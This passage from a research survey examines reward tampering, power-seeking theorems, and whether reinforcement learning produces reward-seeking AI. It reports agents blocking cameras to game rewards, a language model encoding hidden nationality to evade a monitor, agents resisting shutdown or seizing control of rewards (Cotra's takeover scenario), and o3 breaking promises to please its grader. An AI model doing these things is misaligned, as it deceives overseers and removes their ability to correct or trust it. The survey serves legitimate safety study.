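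Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in Camera Dropbox, a small grid world where an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 on every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera first can push in a second box. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this despite the step penalty, which could total at most 0.5 over the 50-step limit, while the second box added 1.

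### Rewards for actions and whole histories

A reward could also depend on what the agent does instead of the state it brings about. If the robot earned 0.8 for every stroke of the broom, however the floor looked, it would gain nothing by putting a photograph on the lens. It would still have a reason to stay switched on, because it can't sweep after shutdown. In a real office, something would have to count the strokes, and that counter would be a new reward channel that the robot might tamper with.

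Goals about whole histories allow even more freedom. Suppose the robot first either glues the photograph over the lens or leaves the lens clear. It then takes two more steps, choosing between two actions at each, and each action produces a different picture if the lens is clear. Four sequences of pictures are possible with a clear lens, but only one with the photograph up. If each sequence's score is drawn independently from the same distribution, leaving the lens clear is best for four-fifths of goals.

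If the goal scores actions and pictures together, the general preference for keeping options open disappears. The robot can still act in four different ways behind the photograph, so four histories follow either choice, and each choice is best for half of all goals. This is little reassurance about any particular agent, since a goal about histories can reward anything, including tampering. And if shutdown ends the robot's actions, fewer histories follow shutdown, so a preference for staying on can return.

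### Sealing the agent in with its operator

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter propose sealing an agent, BoMAI, in a room with its operator and giving it a horizon of one episode. The agent communicates only by printing text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the agent receives 0 for all the remaining steps of the episode, and only then does the door open. In terms of the model, gaining control of the outside world takes longer than the episode lasts, so that control would be of no use to the agent.

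Gaining influence over the operator may take much less time. If misleading the operator takes three steps and honest answers earn 0.8 per step, misleading yields more reward in any episode longer than 15 steps. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter accept that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. They don't consider this dangerous, because people could discover the mistakes and try again. They take blackmail more seriously, since BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward. They answer that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room, which seems right if the operator stays calm enough to remember this.

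Like the agent in Cohen's magic box example, BoMAI has to learn where its reward comes from. It might conclude that the reward is whatever number a certain memory cell holds, and then trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the cell. So the agent might act as if it had an incentive to affect the outside world, even though a causal diagram of the room shows no such incentive.

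To deal with this, BoMAI favours explanations that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. An explanation in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks events elsewhere. If harmful explanations always need more memory than the truth, BoMAI will probably settle on harmless ones eventually, and a heavier penalty on memory makes this more likely. As evidence for this assumption, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter found that successful programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. They acknowledge that this evidence is only loosely related by calling it a proof of concept.

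They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over in some episodes. Both results concern the long run, so the early episodes have no formal guarantee. No one could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world in a great many ways. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online discussion of the design, one participant estimated that the number of evaluations needed for planning is 2 to the power of the episode's length, which is over a billion for an episode of 30 steps. The participant doubted that the result would be smarter than a group of that many people.

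### Replacing the agent's foresight with approval

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) is a more practical way to shorten the horizon. It sets γ to 0 during training and makes up for the lost foresight with the overseer's estimate of how useful each step will be later. If the overseer sees no point in the robot carrying a ladder to the camera and gives that step no approval, the robot has no reason to fetch the ladder, even if the ladder would let it get a perfect count for ever.

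Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has a control incentive on its present state, reward and approval, but not on anything later. In Camera Dropbox, the fully myopic agent pushed one box into the hole and left the camera alone. Longer horizons made tampering more likely. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, they found a horizon that gave good results without tampering.

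Another experiment tested whether a language model would pass hidden information to itself. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide nationality in its tone. In one case, it described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

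This is good evidence that MONA prevents one step from setting up the next, but weaker evidence about whether it prevents models from evading monitors. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The source of the approval was crucial. When the researchers based it on how well a frozen copy of the model did with the rewritten application, the hidden nationality reappeared, because the tone influenced the copy too. The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action looks sensible without seeing how it turns out. This is a serious restriction, since measuring results is often much easier than judging plans.

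MONA also limits what the agent can learn. In theory, it finds the best possible policy if the approval is perfect, and does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects how well the expert would do from that point. But an overseer won't approve of a good idea that looks bad. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which top players at first took for a blunder. A manager who had never heard of mops would give the robot no credit for fetching one, and it would go on sweeping. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought too weak for the safety benefit to outweigh this limit on learning.

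Shortening the horizon doesn't always make an agent safer or less effective. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A myopic agent can also take the first step of a trick because that step looks good by itself. Other parts of the training process can reward long-term effects even when γ is 0, as Krueger and colleagues found with population-based training.

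Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to replace the perfect overseer with one that a real project could build. Heath first confirmed from the original data that ordinary training led to tampering in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none. Heath then trained a program to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to tampering, and used its predictions as the approval. The best agent trained this way never tampered, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the agent with perfect approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents had trained for about a million. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training. The short training also makes the lack of tampering hard to interpret, because an agent that can rarely get one box into the hole may not have had time to learn how to get two in.

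## Whether most goals favour seeking control

The power-seeking theorems count reward functions, so they predict behaviour only if real goals are distributed roughly as the count assumes. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their definition of "most" gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although some are more likely than others in practice. In the simplified Pac-Man, four of the six arrangements favour staying alive. Four of six would also favour survival for a guided missile that could hit its target, circle or fly home, but any missile engineer would choose one of the two that reward hitting the target most.

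Turner has since called it unrealistic to assume that if people might specify one utility function, they might also specify all its rearrangements. He also came to think that studying the optimal policies for a reward function is misleading at all, because in his view reward shapes an agent during training rather than giving it a goal. Turner and Tadepalli had already pointed out in the 2022 paper that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about utility functions that an agent might use internally to compare its plans, but applying them this way requires specifying which utility functions agents are likely to have.

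Several philosophers have asked how much anyone can predict about an agent without knowing that.

### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that we should treat an agent's desires as randomly drawn unless people design them carefully. The desires assign each possible history of the world a number for how satisfying it is. Gallow assumes that every history has the same expected number, that numbers above and below this average are equally likely, and that the numbers for different histories are independent.

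Given two options, an agent like this is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is watering a plant. Differences appear only when there are three or more options, or when one choice leads to further choices.

With three or more options, the agent is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. An uncertain option's expected utility is an average over its possible results, so it tends to be less extreme than the utility of a certain result. An option with a certain result is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect is small. Suppose one option has a certain result, two others each have two equally likely results, and each result's utility is drawn independently from the same bell curve. The agent then chooses the certain option about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%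 of the time.

The agent also leans towards keeping its desires. Suppose the manager offers tonight to reset the cleaning robot so that it wants to polish windows. If the robot accepts, it will polish windows tomorrow, but if it refuses, it can polish or sweep, whichever it prefers.

| Possible history | Tonight's choice |
| --- | --- |
| Reset, then polish windows | Accept |
| No reset, then polish windows | Refuse |
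| No reset, then sweep | Refuse |

If the numbers for the three histories come independently from the same distribution, each history is equally likely to be the best, so the robot refuses two-thirds of the time. Gallow claims only that the figure is above half, because the assumptions allow some histories' numbers to vary more than others'. The details of the choice matter too. If the manager would scrap the robot for refusing, refusal would lead to only one history and the odds would return to evens. (The calculation also assumes that the robot judges tomorrow by tonight's desires, which is the step that Southan and colleagues question.)

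For similar reasons, the agent tends to make choices that lead to more choices. Suppose a game offers a different prize each day for five days, and taking a prize ends the game. Taking the first prize is best for only a fifth of possible desires, so the agent will usually wait.

Gallow warns against reading this as a preference for survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If the game can last ten rounds, the agent has eleven plans, and only one takes the safe option at the start. The bias towards more choices therefore favours playing. The bias against leaving things to chance favours the safe option, since every plan that includes a round of roulette has an uncertain result. Gallow thinks an agent that settles on a plan and sticks to it would still be much more likely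 to play.

These tendencies don't amount to predictions either. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but it would be foolish to bet on either. Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement, which make up the rest of Bostrom's list. An agent with random desires may even be slightly biased against cognitive enhancement, because it can't foresee what a cleverer version of itself would choose.

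Gallow posted a draft of the paper online as *Instrumental Convergence?*, and the best reply to it is in a reader's comments there. The reader first argued that most agents with random goals would gain technology and resources early and use them later. Gallow answered that in such cases more plans begin with gaining power, but those plans also leave more to chance. These effects work against each other, and Gallow didn't know which was stronger.

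The reader then objected that the relevant question is how the best plans begin, not which of two complete plans is better. Even if any plan that begins with improving technology has only an even chance of beating any plan that doesn't, nearly all the best plans may begin that way. Suppose the robot can produce three arrangements of the office with its broom, or nine others if it first fetches a toolbox. In any pair of arrangements, each is equally likely to be preferred, but the best of all twelve has a three-in-four chance of requiring the toolbox.

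The reader added that neither of Gallow's tendencies would apply in a fully predictable world where better technology made each action stronger without adding new ones. Improving technology first would still help achieve most goals in that world. This is a strong objection because it requires only that an agent can predict fairly well what its tools will do.

Other readers objected to the assumption that the values of different histories are unrelated. A goal that ranks one tidy office highly will probably rank a nearly identical office highly too, which can change the count. If the nine arrangements that need the toolbox differ only in the position of one chair, and the robot's goal ignores chairs, they count as one option against the broom's three, so the best option needs the toolbox only a quarter of the time. One reader called the notion of "most goals" arbitrary at best, arguing that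 the only probabilities that matter are those of the goals that actual training methods produce.

### Options that power can't rank

Tarsney does not assume that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. His random goals have to meet only three conditions. Swapping values between outcomes must leave the probability of a goal unchanged, no range of goals may have zero probability, and the chance that an agent is indifferent between all outcomes must be zero. He defines a situation as giving an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes, and he proves results for several meanings of "wider".

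| What the more powerful situation offers | What an agent with random goals does |
| --- | --- |
| Everything the other offers, and more | Is more likely than not to choose it |
| Everything the other offers, with room for improvement in every direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
| A match for everything the other offers once some outcomes trade places, and more | Is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
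| The same match, with room for improvement in every direction | Is more likely than not to choose it |

"Room for improvement in every direction" means that whatever the agent could achieve in the weaker situation, it could do slightly better in the stronger one by shifting some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might have this effect, because they can raise an agent's chance of success at almost anything.

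Gallow warned that results like these can be true but uninteresting. If "power" means an ability an agent can have without giving anything up, then power is useful to any agent, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results also have consequences for agents that must give something up to gain power. An agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome for the chance to be in a situation that leaves room for improvement in every direction.

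The more serious limitation is that many pairs of options can't be ranked by power at all. Suppose the manager draws one of four rooms at random each evening for the robot to clean, and offers the robot one of two privileges. It can strike one room off the list, which leaves a one-third chance for each of the others. Or it can favour one room, which will then come up half the time, with a one-sixth chance for each of the rest. An easy-going robot likes three of the rooms and dislikes one, while a picky robot likes only one. If a room the robot likes is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, the privileges are worth:

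| | Strike one room off | Favour one room | Choose the room outright |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy-going robot | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Picky robot | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The easy-going robot should strike a room off, and the picky robot should favour one. Without knowing which kind of robot is more common, we can't say which privilege a random robot would prefer. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents with random goals. He accepts that most real decisions involve such trade-offs, and that his theorems will often give no prediction for them.

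The last column of the table shows why Tarsney still thinks the thesis could matter. Choosing the room outright is what he calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For both robots, it is at least as good as every alternative. If its only other option were to favour a room, the picky robot would accept any risk below 50% of getting a room it dislikes for the chance to choose outright. The easy-going robot would take no risk, since it can already get everything it wants by striking a room off. Tarsney concludes that absolute or nearly absolute power will tempt most agents unless they would have to sacrifice a lot to get it or their prospects are already very good. He thinks the thesis may be little help in predicting what agents will do if they have many rivals and none can hope for anything close to absolute power.

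He acknowledges that he hasn't argued that real AI systems will have random goals, which is the main weakness of his result as a guide to those systems. He also notes that one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, they all have absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

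But Tarsney has a good answer to Gallow's remark that a tendency is not a prediction. He notes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about, even if it isn't enough to predict that the agent would.

### Useful, pursued and catastrophic

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, a working paper from 2024, had questioned whether the theorems support fears of catastrophe, and Tarsney wrote partly in response. The 2026 version of the argument, in which Thorstad builds on a distinction that Gallow also draws, separates three claims:

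- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals.
- Those agents would be likely to pursue it.
- They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

In a single sentence, Bostrom's definition goes from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will pursue. Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one of them. He says money would help him in many ways, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he had no chance of being caught. Gallow makes the same point about becoming a billionaire, which would be useful but isn't worth the time it would take. An agent would also have to go far beyond ordinary pursuit to cause a catastrophe, since nearly everyone wants some money without trying to take over the world.

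Thorstad argues that the 2021 theorems don't support the claim about catastrophe, because they apply mainly to shutdown. Resistance to shutdown explains why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try to do so.

Thorstad also doubts the counting itself. In an example called Dreamland, engineers replace an agent's single shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. By the logic of the theorems, most reward functions favour going to Dreamland if it is large enough.

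In the earlier example with 100 possible final states, shutdown was best for 1% of reward functions. If the engineers replace shutdown with 900 sheep-counting states, one of those states is best for about 90% of reward functions. This change is unlikely to solve the shutdown problem, so something is probably wrong with the count.

The natural response is that a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. If it gives them all the same reward, the figure falls back to 1%. Thorstad has a lot of sympathy for this response but thinks that making it means giving up the argument. Once we may decide which states an agent would treat as alike, we can no longer conclude much from the number of states alone. The readers who objected to Gallow's independence assumption reached the same problem from the opposite starting point.

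Part of the argument still holds, though, because people build agents to affect the world. Goals about the world distinguish between a clean office, polished windows and a repaired lift, but few of them distinguish one sheep from another. An agent with such a goal has more outcomes worth choosing between if it stays switched on. This argument is weaker than the one the theorems seemed to offer, because it relies on a judgment about which goals people will give to agents.

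Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about an actual agent from facts about rearranged values, because the agent acts on the values it has. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would favour robbery, so half of the possible arrangements favour a crime, but the person still prefers to help. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, the share rises to three-quarters, though the person is no more dangerous than before. The count matters only if the agent was in real danger of ending up with the other values, and Thorstad doubts this of a superintelligent agent that can learn about morality and has had reasonably good training.

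Defenders can reply that engineers can train systems towards many different goals, which is the idea behind Turner and Tadepalli's work on retargetability. An agent might then easily have ended up with other values, though not necessarily with every possible rearrangement of them. Thorstad's evidence on this point is thin. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, and it said no, for sound moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the moral objection in conversation, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do in the middle of a long task.

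Catastrophe is also a stricter standard than the question about feedback requires. A robot that hid one bad report from its manager would be controlling its feedback without disempowering humanity.

### More control than what?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. If it means making the goal more likely to be achieved, the definition needs a baseline for comparison, and doing nothing doesn't always work as that baseline. Suppose a job applicant is certain to be hired unless they pester the employer. Doing nothing secures the job, but it wouldn't count as promoting that goal, because it can't make the job more likely than doing nothing does.

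Sharadin's solution is to say that an action promotes a goal only *rather than* some particular alternative. Keeping quiet rather than pestering the employer promotes getting the job. This sounds like a technicality, but it changes what follows from the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal:

| Comparison | True for almost all goals? | Alarming if true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
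| Extreme resources rather than none | Plausibly | Only if agents often face that choice |
| Extreme resources rather than moderate ones | No | Yes |

Sharadin points out that a person who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop needs a dollar, and that a million dollars would be no more useful. Sharadin adds, half seriously, that if agents were dangerous only when they had to choose between vast resources and none, we could make them safe by giving them a basic income.

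On another account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. Counting a grain of sand promotes the goal of counting every grain on a beach, but getting more money doesn't. Sharadin points out that on this account, gathering resources promotes a goal only if the goal itself involves having them. That makes the argument for convergence fail almost by definition. But the account has trouble with preparation, since fetching a mop doesn't itself make the floor any cleaner. Its defenders usually combine it with an account based on probability, which again raises the question of what to compare the action with.

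Open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, look like an exception, because more computers always mean more digits. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended, and that having extreme resources is different from trying to get them, which is difficult and can go badly wrong. For example, Sharadin would happily own many millions of dollars but would rather not spend a life pursuing them.

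The second answer seems sound, but defenders of convergence can make two replies to the first. A goal that looks easy to satisfy may still leave an agent something to gain. An agent that cares only about the probability of getting the gum has a reason to carry a second dollar, because it might lose the first. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent keeps adding defences around its reward for the same reason. Also, the standard objective in reinforcement learning is a sum of rewards over time, which is open-ended whenever the agent can go on collecting reward. Such goals might be rare among all possible goals but still common among the ones people write down. Sharadin's point about comparison survives both replies, because an agent can have a reason to carry a second dollar without having a reason to rob the shop.

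### Locking the manager out of the camera

Suppose the robot finds the password to the camera's settings, so that both it and the manager can change them. If the robot then changed the password, it alone would control the channel that carries its feedback.

The robot's goal is to have the office clean at the end of the month. In illustrative figures, its chance of success is 98% if it shares control with the manager, who sometimes changes a setting by mistake, and 99% if it has sole control. If the manager notices the new password, the robot is scrapped and fails.

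| Chance that the manager notices | Chance of success after changing the password | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 99.0% | Change it |
| 0.5% | 98.5% | Change it |
| 5% | 94.1% | Leave it alone |

The robot should leave the password alone if the chance of discovery is above about 1%. Sole control is useful to it in every row, so usefulness alone doesn't determine what it will do. If the chance of discovery is 0.5%, the robot gains only half a percentage point by locking the manager out, and another goal, such as even a slight preference for keeping the manager informed, could outweigh that.

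Tarsney's theorem applies cleanly only when the robot risks nothing and can give the password back whenever it likes. Sole control then includes everything that shared control offers, and an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take it. If the robot could be discovered, the two options may no longer be ranked. Gallow's tendencies conflict here, because locking the manager out could prevent a reset and keep more choices open, but the manager's reaction is hard to predict. For Sharadin, the value of sole control would depend on the alternative. Compared with a dead camera, it would help with almost any goal that depends on seeing the office. Compared with a working camera that the manager can also adjust, it adds one percentage point here and would add nothing for many other goals. Thorstad would accept that the example shows control is useful, but not that it settles whether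 a robot with several goals would pursue control, or that it gives any reason to expect a catastrophe.

None of them denies that control over a feedback channel can help agents with many different goals. They also agree that this isn't enough to predict what an agent will do, which depends on its alternatives, the downsides of seeking control and what else it values. Tarsney's point about near-absolute power matters most for the downsides. If the robot could secure the camera so well that nobody could ever take it back or punish the robot for trying, the risk in the table would be close to zero. A gain of one percentage point would then be reason enough to secure it, unless the robot also valued something that the lockout would damage.

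## Whether training produces agents that pursue reward

The cleaning robot's reasons for securing its camera depend on what it values, but engineers don't write values directly into a trained system. They train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters, by adjusting those numbers. The formal models of tampering assume an agent that maximises reward, and a network trained with reward may or may not be such an agent.

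### What a reward does to a network

In the simplest policy-gradient method, the network tries an action, and a training program then changes the parameters by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the parameters, α is a small step size, R is the reward, and the last term is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely in state s. If the robot sweeps a dirty tile and the reward is 8, the update makes it more likely to sweep in similar situations. The training program receives the 8, but the network may never receive it as an input or contain anything that represents it.

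A reward also has no effect until the robot does something to earn it, whereas AIXI could predict that covering the lens would give a perfect score and cover it for that reason.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, concluded that trained agents probably won't have reward as their main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. While a robot is putting rubbish in a bin, he argues, its network is mostly processing rubbish and bins, so reward strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns that a button delivers reward, it has no motive to press it, because reward has never strengthened any thought about getting reward.

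People who expect training to produce agents that pursue reward usually argue that it selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for animals that spread their genes, yet people don't make that their goal. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching the one red object around, training favours an interest in red things as strongly as an interest in reward.

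Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume it has explored enough to find that policy. A real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner adds that an agent that already cares about rubbish would foresee that pressing its reward button might make it care about the button instead, so it would not press it.

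He limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, though he thinks its main lessons apply more widely. He also expects capable agents to care about reward to some extent, as many people do.

### Controlling the button without wanting the reward

In a footnote to the same essay, Quintin Pope writes that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change its values. He classes this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

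This is Omohundro's argument about protecting goals, except that in training the feedback itself changes the goal. If a robot wanted a clean floor and the manager started rewarding it for polishing windows, each reward would make it want to polish windows a little more. The robot would therefore have a reason to interfere with the reward channel even though it doesn't care about reward.

The training rule above suggests how the two kinds of tampering would differ. A reward of 0 leaves the parameters unchanged, so a robot guarding its goal could hold the number sent to the training program at 0, while a robot that wanted reward would hold it at 10. (Many training methods subtract the average reward first, in which case the robot guarding its goal could use any constant.) Engineers who looked only for suspiciously high scores would miss the robot guarding its goal.

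Pope's reason for expecting control requires a robot that understands its own training and judges the future by its present goal. Turner expects little wireheading because an agent that cares about rubbish would avoid the button, which requires the same two things. It is therefore hard to accept Turner's reason while dismissing Pope's.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramár's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers what follows if training gives an agent some goal, though not necessarily reward. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. In the video game CoinRun, an agent was trained with a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with its training.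 When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns an agent in a new situation that can shut down or do something else. Suppose the cleaning robot learned its job in the office and is now in a warehouse with nine bays, and it can stay in any of them. It never saw the warehouse in training, so a compatible goal can assign any rewards there. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the bays gives another compatible goal. Under the new goal, the robot avoids shutdown because it can collect the higher reward at every step by staying in that bay. The swap works for each of the nine bays, so at least nine times as many compatible goals lead the robot to avoid shutdown as to accept it. In general, if there are n places where the agent can stay, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead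 it to avoid shutdown.

A place counts towards n only if the robot is patient enough. If it takes k steps to reach a bay, the condition is

γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ) > 1

With the discount rate γ at 0.5, only bays one step away count. The limit is 22 steps when γ is 0.9 and 459 steps when γ is 0.99.

Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent learns a goal, selected at random from the goals compatible with its training. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, the discount factor γ is high, and the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

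The random choice is the weakest of these. The agents in CoinRun learned one of the two most obvious goals that fit, and nothing suggests that they drew it from all possible reward functions. Because training does not constrain the rewards in the warehouse, the proof applies Turner's count of rearranged rewards to the warehouse alone, and is open to the same objections as that count. A robot that had learned to want clean floors would presumably want them in the warehouse too. The model also gives the reward for shutdown only once, which makes it easier for other options to be worth more than shutdown. Turner's earlier models let an agent collect that reward for ever.

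Some of the goals that fit an agent's training would give it a reason to stay switched on even if it did not care about reward.

### Why training might favour a model of the grader

The best reply to Turner is Michael Cohen's example of an agent that plays many unfamiliar video games, because training that agent strengthens its habit of working out where reward comes from. Turner partly concedes this. He says that if training covers many tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, all of them may strengthen thinking about reward, while habits specific to one task are strengthened only by that task. He also says he hadn't analysed systems that start as language models. Before receiving any reward, those systems have already read a great deal about how people train and test AI.

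Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, describes an imaginary company that uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks. Cotra assumes that the company races to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training is enough to produce one, and that the company takes only basic safety measures. Cotra thinks AI takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold, but adopts the first and third to make the problem clear, without claiming they are true.

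Alex comes to understand that it is a model in training and that its judges make systematic mistakes. Suppose it does 100 tasks, and on five of them the judges prefer a wrong answer that looks good. A policy of doing what the judges intended gets full marks on 95 tasks, while a policy of doing what they will reward, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", gets full marks on all 100. Turner's point about red objects no longer applies here, because training can distinguish between two goals wherever they earn different rewards.

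Cotra expects Alex to seize control of its rewards once people lose control over what it is doing, regardless of its goals. This would let Alex keep its rewards high indefinitely if it wants reward, or give it the freedom and security to pursue something else. If people caught an attempt and gave Alex a large negative reward, they would probably teach it to be more patient.

The five tasks don't prove that Alex would think about its judges, though. It could learn a separate trick for each task, such as adding confident-looking tables, without knowing why the trick works. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether Alex learns one general strategy faster than a collection of narrow ones.

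*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that the variety of training tasks determines whether a network learns to pursue reward. A rough count, simpler than that model, shows the idea. Suppose a network trains for 10,000 rounds and starts out reasoning about its grader in 1% of them. That reasoning gets about 100 rounds of practice, however many kinds of task there are. The other 9,900 rounds are divided among habits specific to each kind of task. With ten kinds, each habit gets 990 rounds, far more than the reasoning about the grader, but with 1,000 kinds, each gets only about ten. The habits and the reasoning get equal practice at 99 kinds of task, or at 999 if the network starts out reasoning about its grader only 0.1% of the time. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off, in which enough variety makes up for a low starting probability.

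Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers checked the framework on several training set-ups and models. Even if it measures the pressures correctly, the strength of the pressure towards reward-seeking in any particular company's training still has to be measured there.

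### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can get undeserved reward without seeking it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing agent that had no concept of a reward but scored highly by spinning a boat around in a way its designers never intended. A model can also seek reward while behaving well. For example, a coding model might refrain from cheating only because it suspects that its grader would notice.

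Watching a model work won't reveal whether it is pursuing reward, as long as the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards what the designers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing what models believed about the grader. Telling a model about the grader in the prompt doesn't work well. Some models recognised the test, and one reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

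The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy of a model read that the grader preferred one style of code while users preferred another, and a second copy read the reverse. The documents described these preferences but never showed an AI acting on them. If each copy then wrote code in the style it had read the grader preferred, the difference between the copies measured reward-seeking.

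The researchers found that they had to set two parties against each other. In a pilot with documents about one party at a time, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that, according to the documents, European law required, reasoning that the leadership would endorse the law.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law rose between the early and late checkpoints. Its behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the late model hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general.

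In the most striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

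The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it had read any documents, so the 87% doesn't show that the documents taught it to lie. The belief that its grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

Two checks support the method. When the researchers trained a model to please the grader, the users or the leadership, the method usually identified the right party, although it did worse with the model trained to please users. It also picked out models that had learned to cheat by rewriting the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

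Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from the internal activity of Anthropic's models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned one. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This suggests that thoughts about the grader play some part in earning reward.

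The o3 trend comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. It was weaker in two of the four main coding tests. The late models might have absorbed the documents better, though the researchers investigated this and several other explanations and found none that fitted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), an attempted replication, compared the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and found no such effect. This could mean that Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking, or that the model didn't absorb the documents. Højmark and colleagues had warned that these are hard to tell apart when their method shows no effect.

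As evidence between Turner's and Cotra's views, the o3 results strongly support the claim that reinforcement learning can make a language model act on its predictions of what its grader will favor, which Turner's essay gave little reason to expect. They are much weaker evidence that such a model pursues reward for its own sake.

### How far ahead a reward-seeker looks

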